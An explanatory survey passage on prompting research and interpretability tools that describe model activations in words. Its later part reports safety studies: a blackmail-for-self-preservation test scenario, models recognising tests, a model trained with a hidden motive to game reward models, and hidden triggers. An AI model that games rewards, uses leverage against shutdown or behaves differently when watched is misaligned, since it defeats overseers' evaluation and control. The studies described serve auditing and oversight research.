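Developers also choose a model's training window, the amount of text it sees at once during training, which is separate from the length of a user's prompt. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from books. At each size, they kept the data and number of training steps the same and varied only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

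Longer windows improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Scores on language understanding and on factual questions without supporting documents peaked at around 2,048 tokens, while predictions of ordinary text were best at around 8,192. The same pattern appeared at all four model sizes.

Uzunoglu and colleagues think that a model is less likely to store information in its parameters when the surrounding text provides it. To test this, they trained existing Qwen3 models further on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents, and varied how many of the eight came from the relevant subject. Models trained with a larger number of relevant documents did better when later given helpful documents, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by wrong ones.

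These results suggest that training can affect how much context a model needs, because a model that has learned to look things up may require its users to supply more. They don't mean that users should keep prompts under 2,048 tokens. The models trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, so the best context window for a large commercial model could be very different.

### The same game in different stories

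Framing experiments change the story around a decision. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), although both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

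A language model turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into thousands of stories about business, politics, sport and social life, with the players as allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 75% of the stories about twenty-first-century world politics but only 26% of those about sport. The choices varied just as much when a model identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

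Averages again hid large effects of the setting. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real and imaginary settings, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation rate fell from 98% in real settings to 37% in imaginary ones.

Robinson and Burden also presented every story twice, swapping which choice was option A and which was option B. This changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% for GPT-4o. The effect of the swap is easier to interpret than the effect of changing the story, because a story about allies carries information about the situation and the labels don't. People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how a game is framed. The stories described the outcomes in words instead of points, so some may not have conveyed exactly the same payoffs. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

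### Explaining the effects and predicting new ones

An experiment on prompts can show that moving a document lowers accuracy without showing why. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces models' tendency to overlook the middle of a text to the tasks they are trained on. Training on tasks that require recalling information from far back makes models favour the beginning, training on tasks that depend mainly on recent information makes them favour the end, and training on both makes them less accurate in the middle than at either end. The researchers found this by varying the training tasks, which can't be done by reordering prompts for a finished model. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers had to intervene on Claude 3.5 Haiku's features to learn how the harmful statement interfered with its answers.

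Robinson and Burden likewise say that their experiment doesn't explain the models' choices, but they could partly predict those choices. A simple statistical model that used only the topic, the setting, the relationship and the order of the options predicted GPT-4o's decisions with 70% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing "cooperate". The accuracy for Llama was 74%. These predictions are for more stories of the same kinds, and a story on a new topic would be a harder test.

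The effects of combined changes are also difficult to predict from experiments that test each change separately. *Mixing Matters* (2026), a small exploratory study, found that a prompt's layout could alter the effect of a document's position as much as switching to a different model family. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to the same questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than with either change alone. The order in which they applied the changes also affected the result.

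## Qualitative study of prompts: interviews, case studies and practitioners' rules

An experiment on prompts can only test a change that somebody has already thought of. Before anyone could measure the effect of leaving out the reader's age, someone had to notice that people leave it out. Qualitative researchers look for such things by watching people write prompts, interviewing them, and reading and sorting failed answers. Practitioners do much the same less formally. They need usable answers now, and nobody can calculate what a prompt must contain, so they write down rules that seem to work.

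### Watching people write prompts

In an observation study, people work on a set task while researchers record each prompt and ask them to explain it. Interview studies rely on what people remember of their own projects. In an early example, Jiang et al. (2022) interviewed industry teams building prototypes by writing prompts. They saw prompting as a promising design material because people with no training in machine learning could create new functions in ordinary language.

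In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot and studied how they tried to improve the chatbot's prompts. The participants tried whatever occurred to them instead of testing systematically. They expected the model to take instructions as a person would, and they generalized too readily.

That last mistake is easy to make with the bare Mercury request. Suppose the model writes about the planet half the time. If the parent adds "please be careful" and gets a page about the planet, the words seem to have worked, but the parent had a 50% chance of getting one without them.

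Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions. The programming problems matched the students' skills, and software checked the model's code, but the students still struggled to write and edit prompts. Few developed a clear strategy. Students kept adding detail to a failing prompt even when starting again would have worked better. Many began by writing as if to a person and used more programming terms by the end.

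When a group writes a prompt, its members may also disagree about what they want. *Botender* (2025) describes a system that lets online communities write a bot's instructions together. The system generates scenarios that members may not have considered, to start a discussion about how the bot should behave. In an online experiment, participants found these scenarios more useful than ordinary test cases for revealing disagreements, and the researchers then observed six Discord servers using the system for five days. In such cases the prompt is incomplete because the group has not yet made a decision. A parent and a teacher could similarly discover, on reading a page about Mercury, that one of them wanted a story and the other wanted facts.

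Interviews are good evidence of what people believe about their prompts, but people can be wrong about why a prompt failed. The students in these studies often blamed their vocabulary, and testing that explanation required examining their prompts more closely.

### Reading one attempt after another

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. A student saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of correct results, and described in words what the function should do. A model wrote the code from the name, the inputs and the description, without seeing the examples. If the code failed, the student could try again.

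One problem asked for the total of a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply, add and apply the tax, but the code failed some tests. It passed after the student added that the result should have at most two decimal places. Another student also left out the rounding. Their second prompt made a trivial change, and their third explained the structure of the grocery list, which was already clear. Their fourth supplied a different missing detail. The student then gave up, though adding a sentence about rounding would have produced a prompt that worked for others.

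To compare 303 such sequences, experienced teachers drew up a list of "clues" for each problem, which were pieces of information about what the function should do. They marked which clues each student's first prompt contained, and whether each later edit added a clue, deleted one, changed its level of detail or did none of these. Final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students whose edits led them back to a failure they had already seen eventually solved the problem in 30% of cases, compared with 72% for the others.

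Vocabulary mattered much less. Replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones did not reliably raise the success rate, although some wrong terms, such as "print" instead of "return", lowered it.

These figures support the view that missing information is the main problem, but a 40% success rate is too high to fit the paper's statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". Lucchetti and colleagues read the exceptions and explained most of them. Some prompts contained answers that fitted only the tests. In others, the function's name, which is part of the prompt, supplied the missing clue. The teachers had also compiled the clues partly from what successful prompts tended to include, so some link between clues and success is unsurprising.

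Close reading also revealed a failure that no list of clues would have predicted. One student wrote a complete prompt that correctly asked for the total mass of the planets in a table that also held other objects. Because the table was named "planets", the word "planet" was ambiguous, and the model took "if the key is a planet" to mean "if the key is in the table called planets".

### Turning failures into a checklist

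The teachers could list the clues because they knew what a correct function had to do. A page of writing usually has no such list, so people have to build one from the failures. Social scientists call the first step open coding, in which they read the material and give each piece a short label without choosing the labels beforehand. They then group related labels into categories (axial coding) and apply the categories to new material to see whether they fit (selective coding).

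Suppose the parent runs "write a page about Mercury" 20 times, reads all the pages and writes a note on each thing that is wrong. The notes might sort like this:

| Notes on the failed pages | Category | What the parent adds |
|---|---|---|
| "About thermometers"; "all about the Roman god" | Sense intended | The planet |
| "Says 'orbital resonance' and never explains it"; "sentences far too long" | Reader | An eight-year-old reading alone |
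| "Nice, but nothing they did in class" | Purpose | Homework on why planets have different days and years |
| "A list of facts"; "runs to three pages" | Form | One page in short paragraphs |
| "Tells children to look for Mercury beside the Sun" | Limits | No activities that involve looking towards the Sun |

The right-hand column is nearly a finished prompt, and the parent can reuse the middle column as a checklist for a page about volcanoes. Few parents would think of the last row before reading a page that went wrong.

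The next step is to run the new prompt and read a fresh set of pages. If several fail for a reason that fits none of the five categories, such as invented facts, the checklist needs another line or the model can't do the task reliably. Rereading only the original 20 pages would make the checklist look better than it is, because the parent built it to fit them.

The parent's standard may also change during the reading. Page 3 might seem fine until page 12 explains the length of Mercury's day with a birthday party, after which page 3 looks dull. The parent then has to rejudge the earlier pages by the new standard, or the notes will mix the two. In the notation used earlier for context need, s has changed. A measurement that fixed s at the start would be more consistent, but it would measure something the parent no longer wants.

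### Classifying prompting techniques

The best-known classification of prompting techniques is *The Prompt Report*, by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024). They searched three sources of papers with 44 keywords and found 4,247 unique records. People labelled some of these by hand, GPT-4 sorted the rest, and 1,565 relevant papers remained. The researchers used these papers to compile 58 techniques for text prompts, in six categories, and definitions of 33 terms. GPT-4 found only 75% of the relevant papers in a check on 100 papers, so the list may have gaps.

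Two people independently judged 300 of the papers and agreed on 92%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if two people used each label just as often but at random. Schulhoff and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, which implies that e was about 0.58, since (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.81. The correction matters most for rare labels. Two people who each pick 5% of items at random agree on about 90% of all items, mostly because both left the item out.

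That agreement concerned which papers to include, not how to categorize each technique. The report acknowledges that some techniques fit several categories and places each where it seems most relevant. Other surveys from the same year divided the field differently. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) has seven categories, while *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts more than 29 techniques by what people use them for. Any of these schemes can be used, just as a library can be arranged by subject or by author.

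The taxonomies have been useful for teaching. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, explains the six categories with examples from research and leaves out automated methods, which most academics don't use. But a list of techniques gives only limited help with context need. The parent might learn from it to include an example page or ask the model to criticise its own draft, but wouldn't learn from it that the age is missing.

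*The Prompt Report* also lists the parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, examples, the output format and a role for the model. Everything else goes under "additional information". The report advises against calling this part "context", because the word has too many other meanings in the field. For the homework page, the reader and the purpose would both go under this heading, and they are most of what the parent left out.

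### The rules developers write for coding agents

Practitioners' rules for prompts first spread as tips in online forums. Electronic Book Review's *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), a humanities essay, traces the word "prompt" from the classroom assignment through the command line to the language model. It notes that teachers often think an assignment is clear when students find it obscure, and argues that tools for refining prompts have extended trial and error more than removed it.

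Companies have since turned some of these tips into official guidance on context engineering, the work of choosing what a model receives. The clearest example is the instruction file for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. Developers add a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a project, and the agent loads it at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

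According to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), the companies behind these agents recommend such files, and many agents have a command that writes one automatically. In Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex, the command instructs the agent to write an overview of the project. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it instructs the agent to write only a high-level overview and to avoid listing parts that it could easily discover. A developer who follows this sensible-sounding advice still has no way to tell when the overview contains enough.

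In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects to examine what developers write. For the open coding, they had three language models suggest labels for the headings in the Claude Code files. One researcher chose among the suggestions or wrote a new label, and two others reviewed the results. This produced 61 labels, which three people merged into 16 categories. Two people then applied the categories to a sample of 332 files.

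Instructions about testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and the project's architecture in 68.1%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues consider a worrying gap. They may be right, but how often an instruction appears is a poor guide to how much an agent needs it. Developers may leave out security because they forgot it, because the agent already handles it well enough, or because another document covers it.

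The two people who applied the categories agreed on 80.3% of the labels that at least one of them applied, which isn't directly comparable to the 92% in *The Prompt Report* because the figures count different things. If one also counts the categories that both people left off a file, they disagreed on 438 of 5,312 decisions (332 × 16) and agreed on about 92%. Assuming they used the labels about equally often, kappa is roughly 0.82 across all the categories together.

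The researchers also added categories for maintenance and debugging, which were missing from the same group's earlier study of 253 Claude Code files, when they found instructions that fitted nowhere else. The taxonomy therefore describes the files they had read, and a new kind of agent could require another revision.

Between 59% and 67% of the files changed more than once, depending on the agent. In a sample of 100 changes, 66 added instructions and 19 deleted some. Developers seem to add a rule when something goes wrong and rarely remove one, much as the students in Babe and colleagues' study kept extending their prompts.

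A rule also has no effect unless the agent loads the file that contains it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they load instruction files in different ways. Codex joins all the instruction files from the project's top folder down to the current one. Mistral Vibe loads files in lower folders only when the agent reads something there. Hermes uses the first file it finds and blocks the whole file if any of the text resembles an attack. The same files can therefore give these three agents different contexts.

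### Whether the instruction files help

Three studies from 2026 ran agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 438 tasks, 138 of which came from projects whose developers had written such a file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues) tested Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, repeating each three times.

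| Study | Effect on success | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change, whether a model or a developer wrote the file | Cost up by about 20% with files written by a model |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured, apart from a rough check of 50 results | Median running time down by 29% |
| Khatri | No detectable change (Claude Code 53% without and 56% with the file, Codex 59% and 57%) | Little change, except in one project |

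Khatri's result on success is weak evidence by itself. By his calculations, a study with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. The larger study makes a big general benefit unlikely, at least for Python projects, though files written by developers did significantly better than those written by a model.

The agents did act on the instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' commands by purpose, adding a new category whenever none fitted (a machine version of open coding). The model produced 334 categories, which the researchers merged into ten. Agents with instruction files ran more tests and read more of the project. They used the software tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. However, the overviews in the files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. The most likely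 explanation is that much of what the files contain is either information the agent can find by itself or instructions for extra work that doesn't affect the result.

Khatri read the failed attempts to find out why the files hadn't helped, concentrating on those that failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent had built a complete optimisation with a bug in it. In another, the program had to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent's version renewed them only after a request had failed. Adding the real instruction file never turned one of these near misses into a success, and Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project.

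The first case supports Khatri. The second is debatable, because one more sentence in the request ("renew the credentials before they expire") might well have been enough. Khatri counts it as a poor design choice, while someone studying context need could count it as missing information. His test shows that the existing file didn't contain what the agent needed, but it doesn't show that no text could have supplied it.

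The exception in the table suggests what makes an instruction useful. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it ran the set 2.44 times and finished about 23% sooner. The result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned, so it is only suggestive. But the running time of a test suite is hard to learn from reading code, and knowing it changes what a sensible agent does. Similar facts in other projects' files, if they were there, might partly explain why Lulla and colleagues found faster runs.

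### "Navigating latent space"

Some practitioners describe prompting as navigating latent space. In their view, a few well-chosen words move the model to a region of meaning that contains the right kind of answer. They think a list of instructions is the wrong way to picture prompting.

The picture can lead people to try prompts they might otherwise overlook. A parent who has asked without success for something "simple and lively but not babyish" could instead ask for a museum label for a model of the planet Mercury in the children's gallery. Labels like this are a familiar kind of writing with a recognizable tone, a typical length and short sentences, so naming one may work better than adding another paragraph of instructions.

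The Bayesian account of prompting explains the parent's success without any geometry, since "museum label" is strong evidence about what kind of text comes next. The success therefore doesn't show that the parent navigated latent space. Different words do lead to different points in that space, but this is also true of prompts that fail.

To steer a model with prompts, a person also needs to know where concepts lie in its activations and which way each phrase moves them. Nobody can yet say in general how far a given phrase from the parent will move the activations towards "suitable for an eight-year-old", or whether that quality has a single direction. Some distances and angles on a map of the activations would depend on the researcher's conventions. The effect of a direction can also change, as it did in Gemma after the conversation about chakras.

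*Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text prompts, which work through discrete words and their meanings, from vector prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of words. Training can adjust those numbers by tiny amounts in any direction. In a test where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model graded the sentiment of sentences, vector prompts kept improving as the researchers supplied more labelled examples, while text prompts soon stopped improving.

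Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of prompt. But the training method may explain part of it, because they trained the vectors with direct access to the model's gradients (the exact effect of each small change on the error), which a method that rewrites text can't use in the same way. They also tested only one model on one task, in a paper arguing that companies should offer vector prompts to customers. Still, if the distinction is right, "navigation" is a less literal description of typing prompts than of training vectors.

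The navigation picture is a useful way to think of things to try, but it is not yet a scientific claim. It would become one if researchers could use it to make predictions. For example, a researcher could measure the activations for the parent's request and predict which of two new phrases would improve the page more. The map would be worth having if those predictions were better than the guesses of someone who had only read the phrases.

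### From categories to measurements

Measurement depends on this kind of qualitative reading, even though a sceptic could say that the reading itself varies too much with the reader to count as measurement. Khatri's sorting of failures is open to dispute, and the parent's checklist reflects one parent's taste. But Lucchetti and colleagues could calculate the 86% and 40% success rates only because teachers had first read the prompts and written down the clues. Experiments that remove information from a task likewise need a list of things to remove.

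Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, show how the two kinds of work can be combined. They adapted five categories from an earlier classification of instruction files: project overview, function descriptions, implementation details, tests, and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of the 31 non-empty combinations of these categories, an agent studied a small Python library and wrote an instruction file, and then an agent using the same model tried to rebuild the library from that file alone. They did this for five libraries with two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4.

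Including every category didn't reliably give the best result, and the best category depended on the model. With Gemma 4, no rebuilt library passed all the original tests, and files with function descriptions most often led to a partial pass. With GPT-5.4, about 13% of the libraries passed every test, and files with rebuilding steps had the highest rate of full passes. Polandra and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding a library from a description is an unusual task, but the result gives reason for caution about advice that doesn't name a model. The beginners who learned to write in programming terms were also adapting to one model, which is now obsolete.

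The parent could run the same kind of test on the homework checklist. Its five lines allow 32 possible prompts, including the bare request, but testing the full prompt and then dropping one line at a time would take only six versions. The parent might find that a newer model writes about the planet without being told to, but that stating the reader's age still makes a large difference.

But categories can be too broad for this purpose. In an instruction file, the warning about the 20-minute test suite and a routine command for running the tests both belong under "testing". An experiment that adds or removes the whole category measures only their combined effect. Someone would have to read the agent's attempts to discover that it was the warning that mattered.

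## Describing a model's internal states in words

Reading failed pages can show a parent what a prompt lacked, but not which missing details the model had filled in when it started writing. Several new tools are meant to reveal those details by translating the model's activations into ordinary language. If they worked perfectly, the parent could run one on the bare request about Mercury, read "encyclopedia article on the planet, adult reader", and see what to add. But nobody has a correct translation to compare the description with.

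### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers test a description of an activation by checking whether it contains enough information to rebuild that activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use three copies of a language model. One copy, the target, is the model under study and stays unchanged. As the target processes a text, the researchers record its activation at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.

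The verbalizer describes an activation in four or five short passages. The researchers prompt it to explain a vector, and they insert the activation where the numbers for one word of the prompt would normally go. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the original activation from the passages alone.

As with a sparse autoencoder, the error is |h − ĥ|², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

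FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its parameters a little each time to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and those like the second less likely.

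This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off, and first trained both networks on the resulting summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

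The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the variation in a model's activations a description captures, not how much that variation matters. Suppose the difference between a page for an adult and a page for a child accounts for 1% of the variance. A description could leave out the reader's age and still score 0.99.

### Tests on users' traits and hidden assumptions

Researchers can't list everything an activation encodes, but they can choose texts where they expect it to encode something specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests this way. They found, for example, that the descriptions included user traits, such as gender or occupation, that one could infer from the context. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 score rose from 83% to 86%.

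The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are therefore evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but not that anyone needs the tool to get it.

A case in which the model misread the user provides a better argument for the tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each ending in a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such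 examples.

Someone who had read only the prompt would have had no reason to look for Russian. This kind of information would be useful to people who want to know what context a model needs, because a user can often correct a wrong assumption with one sentence.

### Signs that Claude recognised a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. The results are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

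To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted a response as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports how often the measure found awareness of being tested. It found this in 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

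Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believed it was in a test, so the researchers made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief. They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

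These results support comparisons between situations, but the percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens are checked. If 0.5% of descriptions referred to a test, spread randomly across responses, checking ten tokens per response would mark about 5% of responses as showing awareness, and checking 50 would mark about 22%. The method can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail simulation, it found awareness less often than Claude openly wrote about being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant passage.

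### How a description can be wrong

A description can be partly false and still lead to a good reconstruction of the activation. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The name may have helped the reconstructor, because an activation for a text about that chronicle is probably close to one for a text about Korean records in general. Training rewards the verbalizer for useful clues, whether or not they are true.

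The researchers tested this by deleting claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too unreliable to show whether any single claim was true.

Claims that appeared at several of the last ten tokens of a text were also more likely to be true, as were claims about general themes rather than names or quotations. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and don't rely on single details. But they could test these patterns only on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The patterns may not hold for claims about how the model reached its answer.

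A description might also hide information in a private code. For instance, the verbalizer could learn to use the order of the passages as a signal to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor must have relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

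Steering gives a more direct test. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot, the descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activations. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

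The edit might have worked only because it made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The description had therefore captured something that affected the model's choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Claude's public interface.

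The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can also add conclusions of its own. Given an activation that encodes only "homework", it might write "for a young child" because the two often go together. A parent reading this description would wrongly conclude that the target model had already taken the child's age into account.

Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models scored such recipes higher. AI agents that investigated the model with natural language autoencoders, but without access to its training data, discovered the motive 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the verbalizer, the part of the autoencoder that describes activations in words, started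 as a copy of the altered model, so it may have supplied some of the information from its own parameters instead of reading it from the activations. An auditor looking for a hidden motive could use information from either source, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know what the model is using at a particular moment.

### Activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not include the thing a researcher wants to know. Activation oracles instead answer specific questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

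h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h has a length of 5 and v is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, the oracle receives an extra (3, 4). It would receive the same if v were (12, 16), so it gets no information about the original activation's length. Natural language autoencoders also rescale every activation to a standard length. Both tools can therefore use the relative strengths of the planet and metal features in an activation, but not its length.

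Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the target model's system prompt, such as what tone it required, and others were yes/no questions about a text. According to *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post that criticises the method, about 600,000 examples involved predicting the words just before or after the activations.

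The tests were quite different from the training. One used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. In another test, a model followed a secret instruction given in code, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Overall, oracles gave the best results on three of four tasks, even against methods that only questioned the model or manipulated its prompt.

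Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles released for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when asked for more. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion. The oracles had mostly learned to predict nearby words, so they could recover part of the original text from the activations and paraphrase it.

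Text inversion would be easy to miss in the homework page example. If the prompt contains "for an eight-year-old" and the oracle's output is that the reader is a child, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase. We couldn't tell from this whether the model was going to write in shorter sentences. A better test would use a prompt that never states the reader's age but still leads the model to write for a child.

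The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. If the parent asks "Is this page for a child?", the oracle's answer may be based on the question alone, whereas an autoencoder receives no such cue. An autoencoder's unprompted mention of a child therefore deserves more weight, though it can also be wrong.

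*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to fix these problems by changing the training data. The new examples used text that the target model had written, and questions that an oracle couldn't answer by recovering nearby words. The reductions in vagueness and invented detail were statistically significant but modest.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens gives a list of single words instead of a written description. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in each number of an activation would affect each number in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a table called a Jacobian. The researchers average the tables over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer.

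Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of a token y for an activation h is

score(y) = g(y) · Jh

where g(y) is the output vector that the model keeps for y. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output vectors directly to h. This works badly if the model stores information differently in earlier layers.

Suppose "planet" has the output vector (1, 0) and "metal" has (0, 1), but at layer 20 the two numbers are in the opposite order, so the activation (1, 3) mostly represents "planet". The logit lens gives "metal" a score of 3 and "planet" a score of 1. The correct J swaps the two numbers to give (3, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives "planet" the higher score.

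Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later, rather than just what it would do in one prompt. The lens may list words that don't appear in the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the lens also produced "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

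The lens is only a matrix followed by the model's usual final step, so it can't add conclusions the way a verbalizer can. Its results can still be misleading, because an average over 1,000 prompts may not describe what an activation does in an unusual prompt. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, and they mainly show the next word of the answer in the last few layers.

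The lens also has entries only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Child" might appear on the list for the homework page, but that word wouldn't show whether the child was eight or twelve. The researchers suggest ways to extend the lens to longer phrases.

Other researchers have already improved the lens. The R-lens traces effects back through the network differently, which makes the results for early layers more faithful. In the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey describe the J++ lens, which includes this change and also sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly remove clusters that would add noise. The J++ lens was better than both earlier versions at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked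 for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might need to represent "France" without writing it.

### Concepts without names

All these tools depend on words, so they may miss a concept that has no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers as a possible example. A model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to describe it, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

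Chess is useful for studying such concepts because players can show they have understood an idea without describing it. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in its network that human players might not know. They compared AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred with those for worse lines, and found directions that separated the two.

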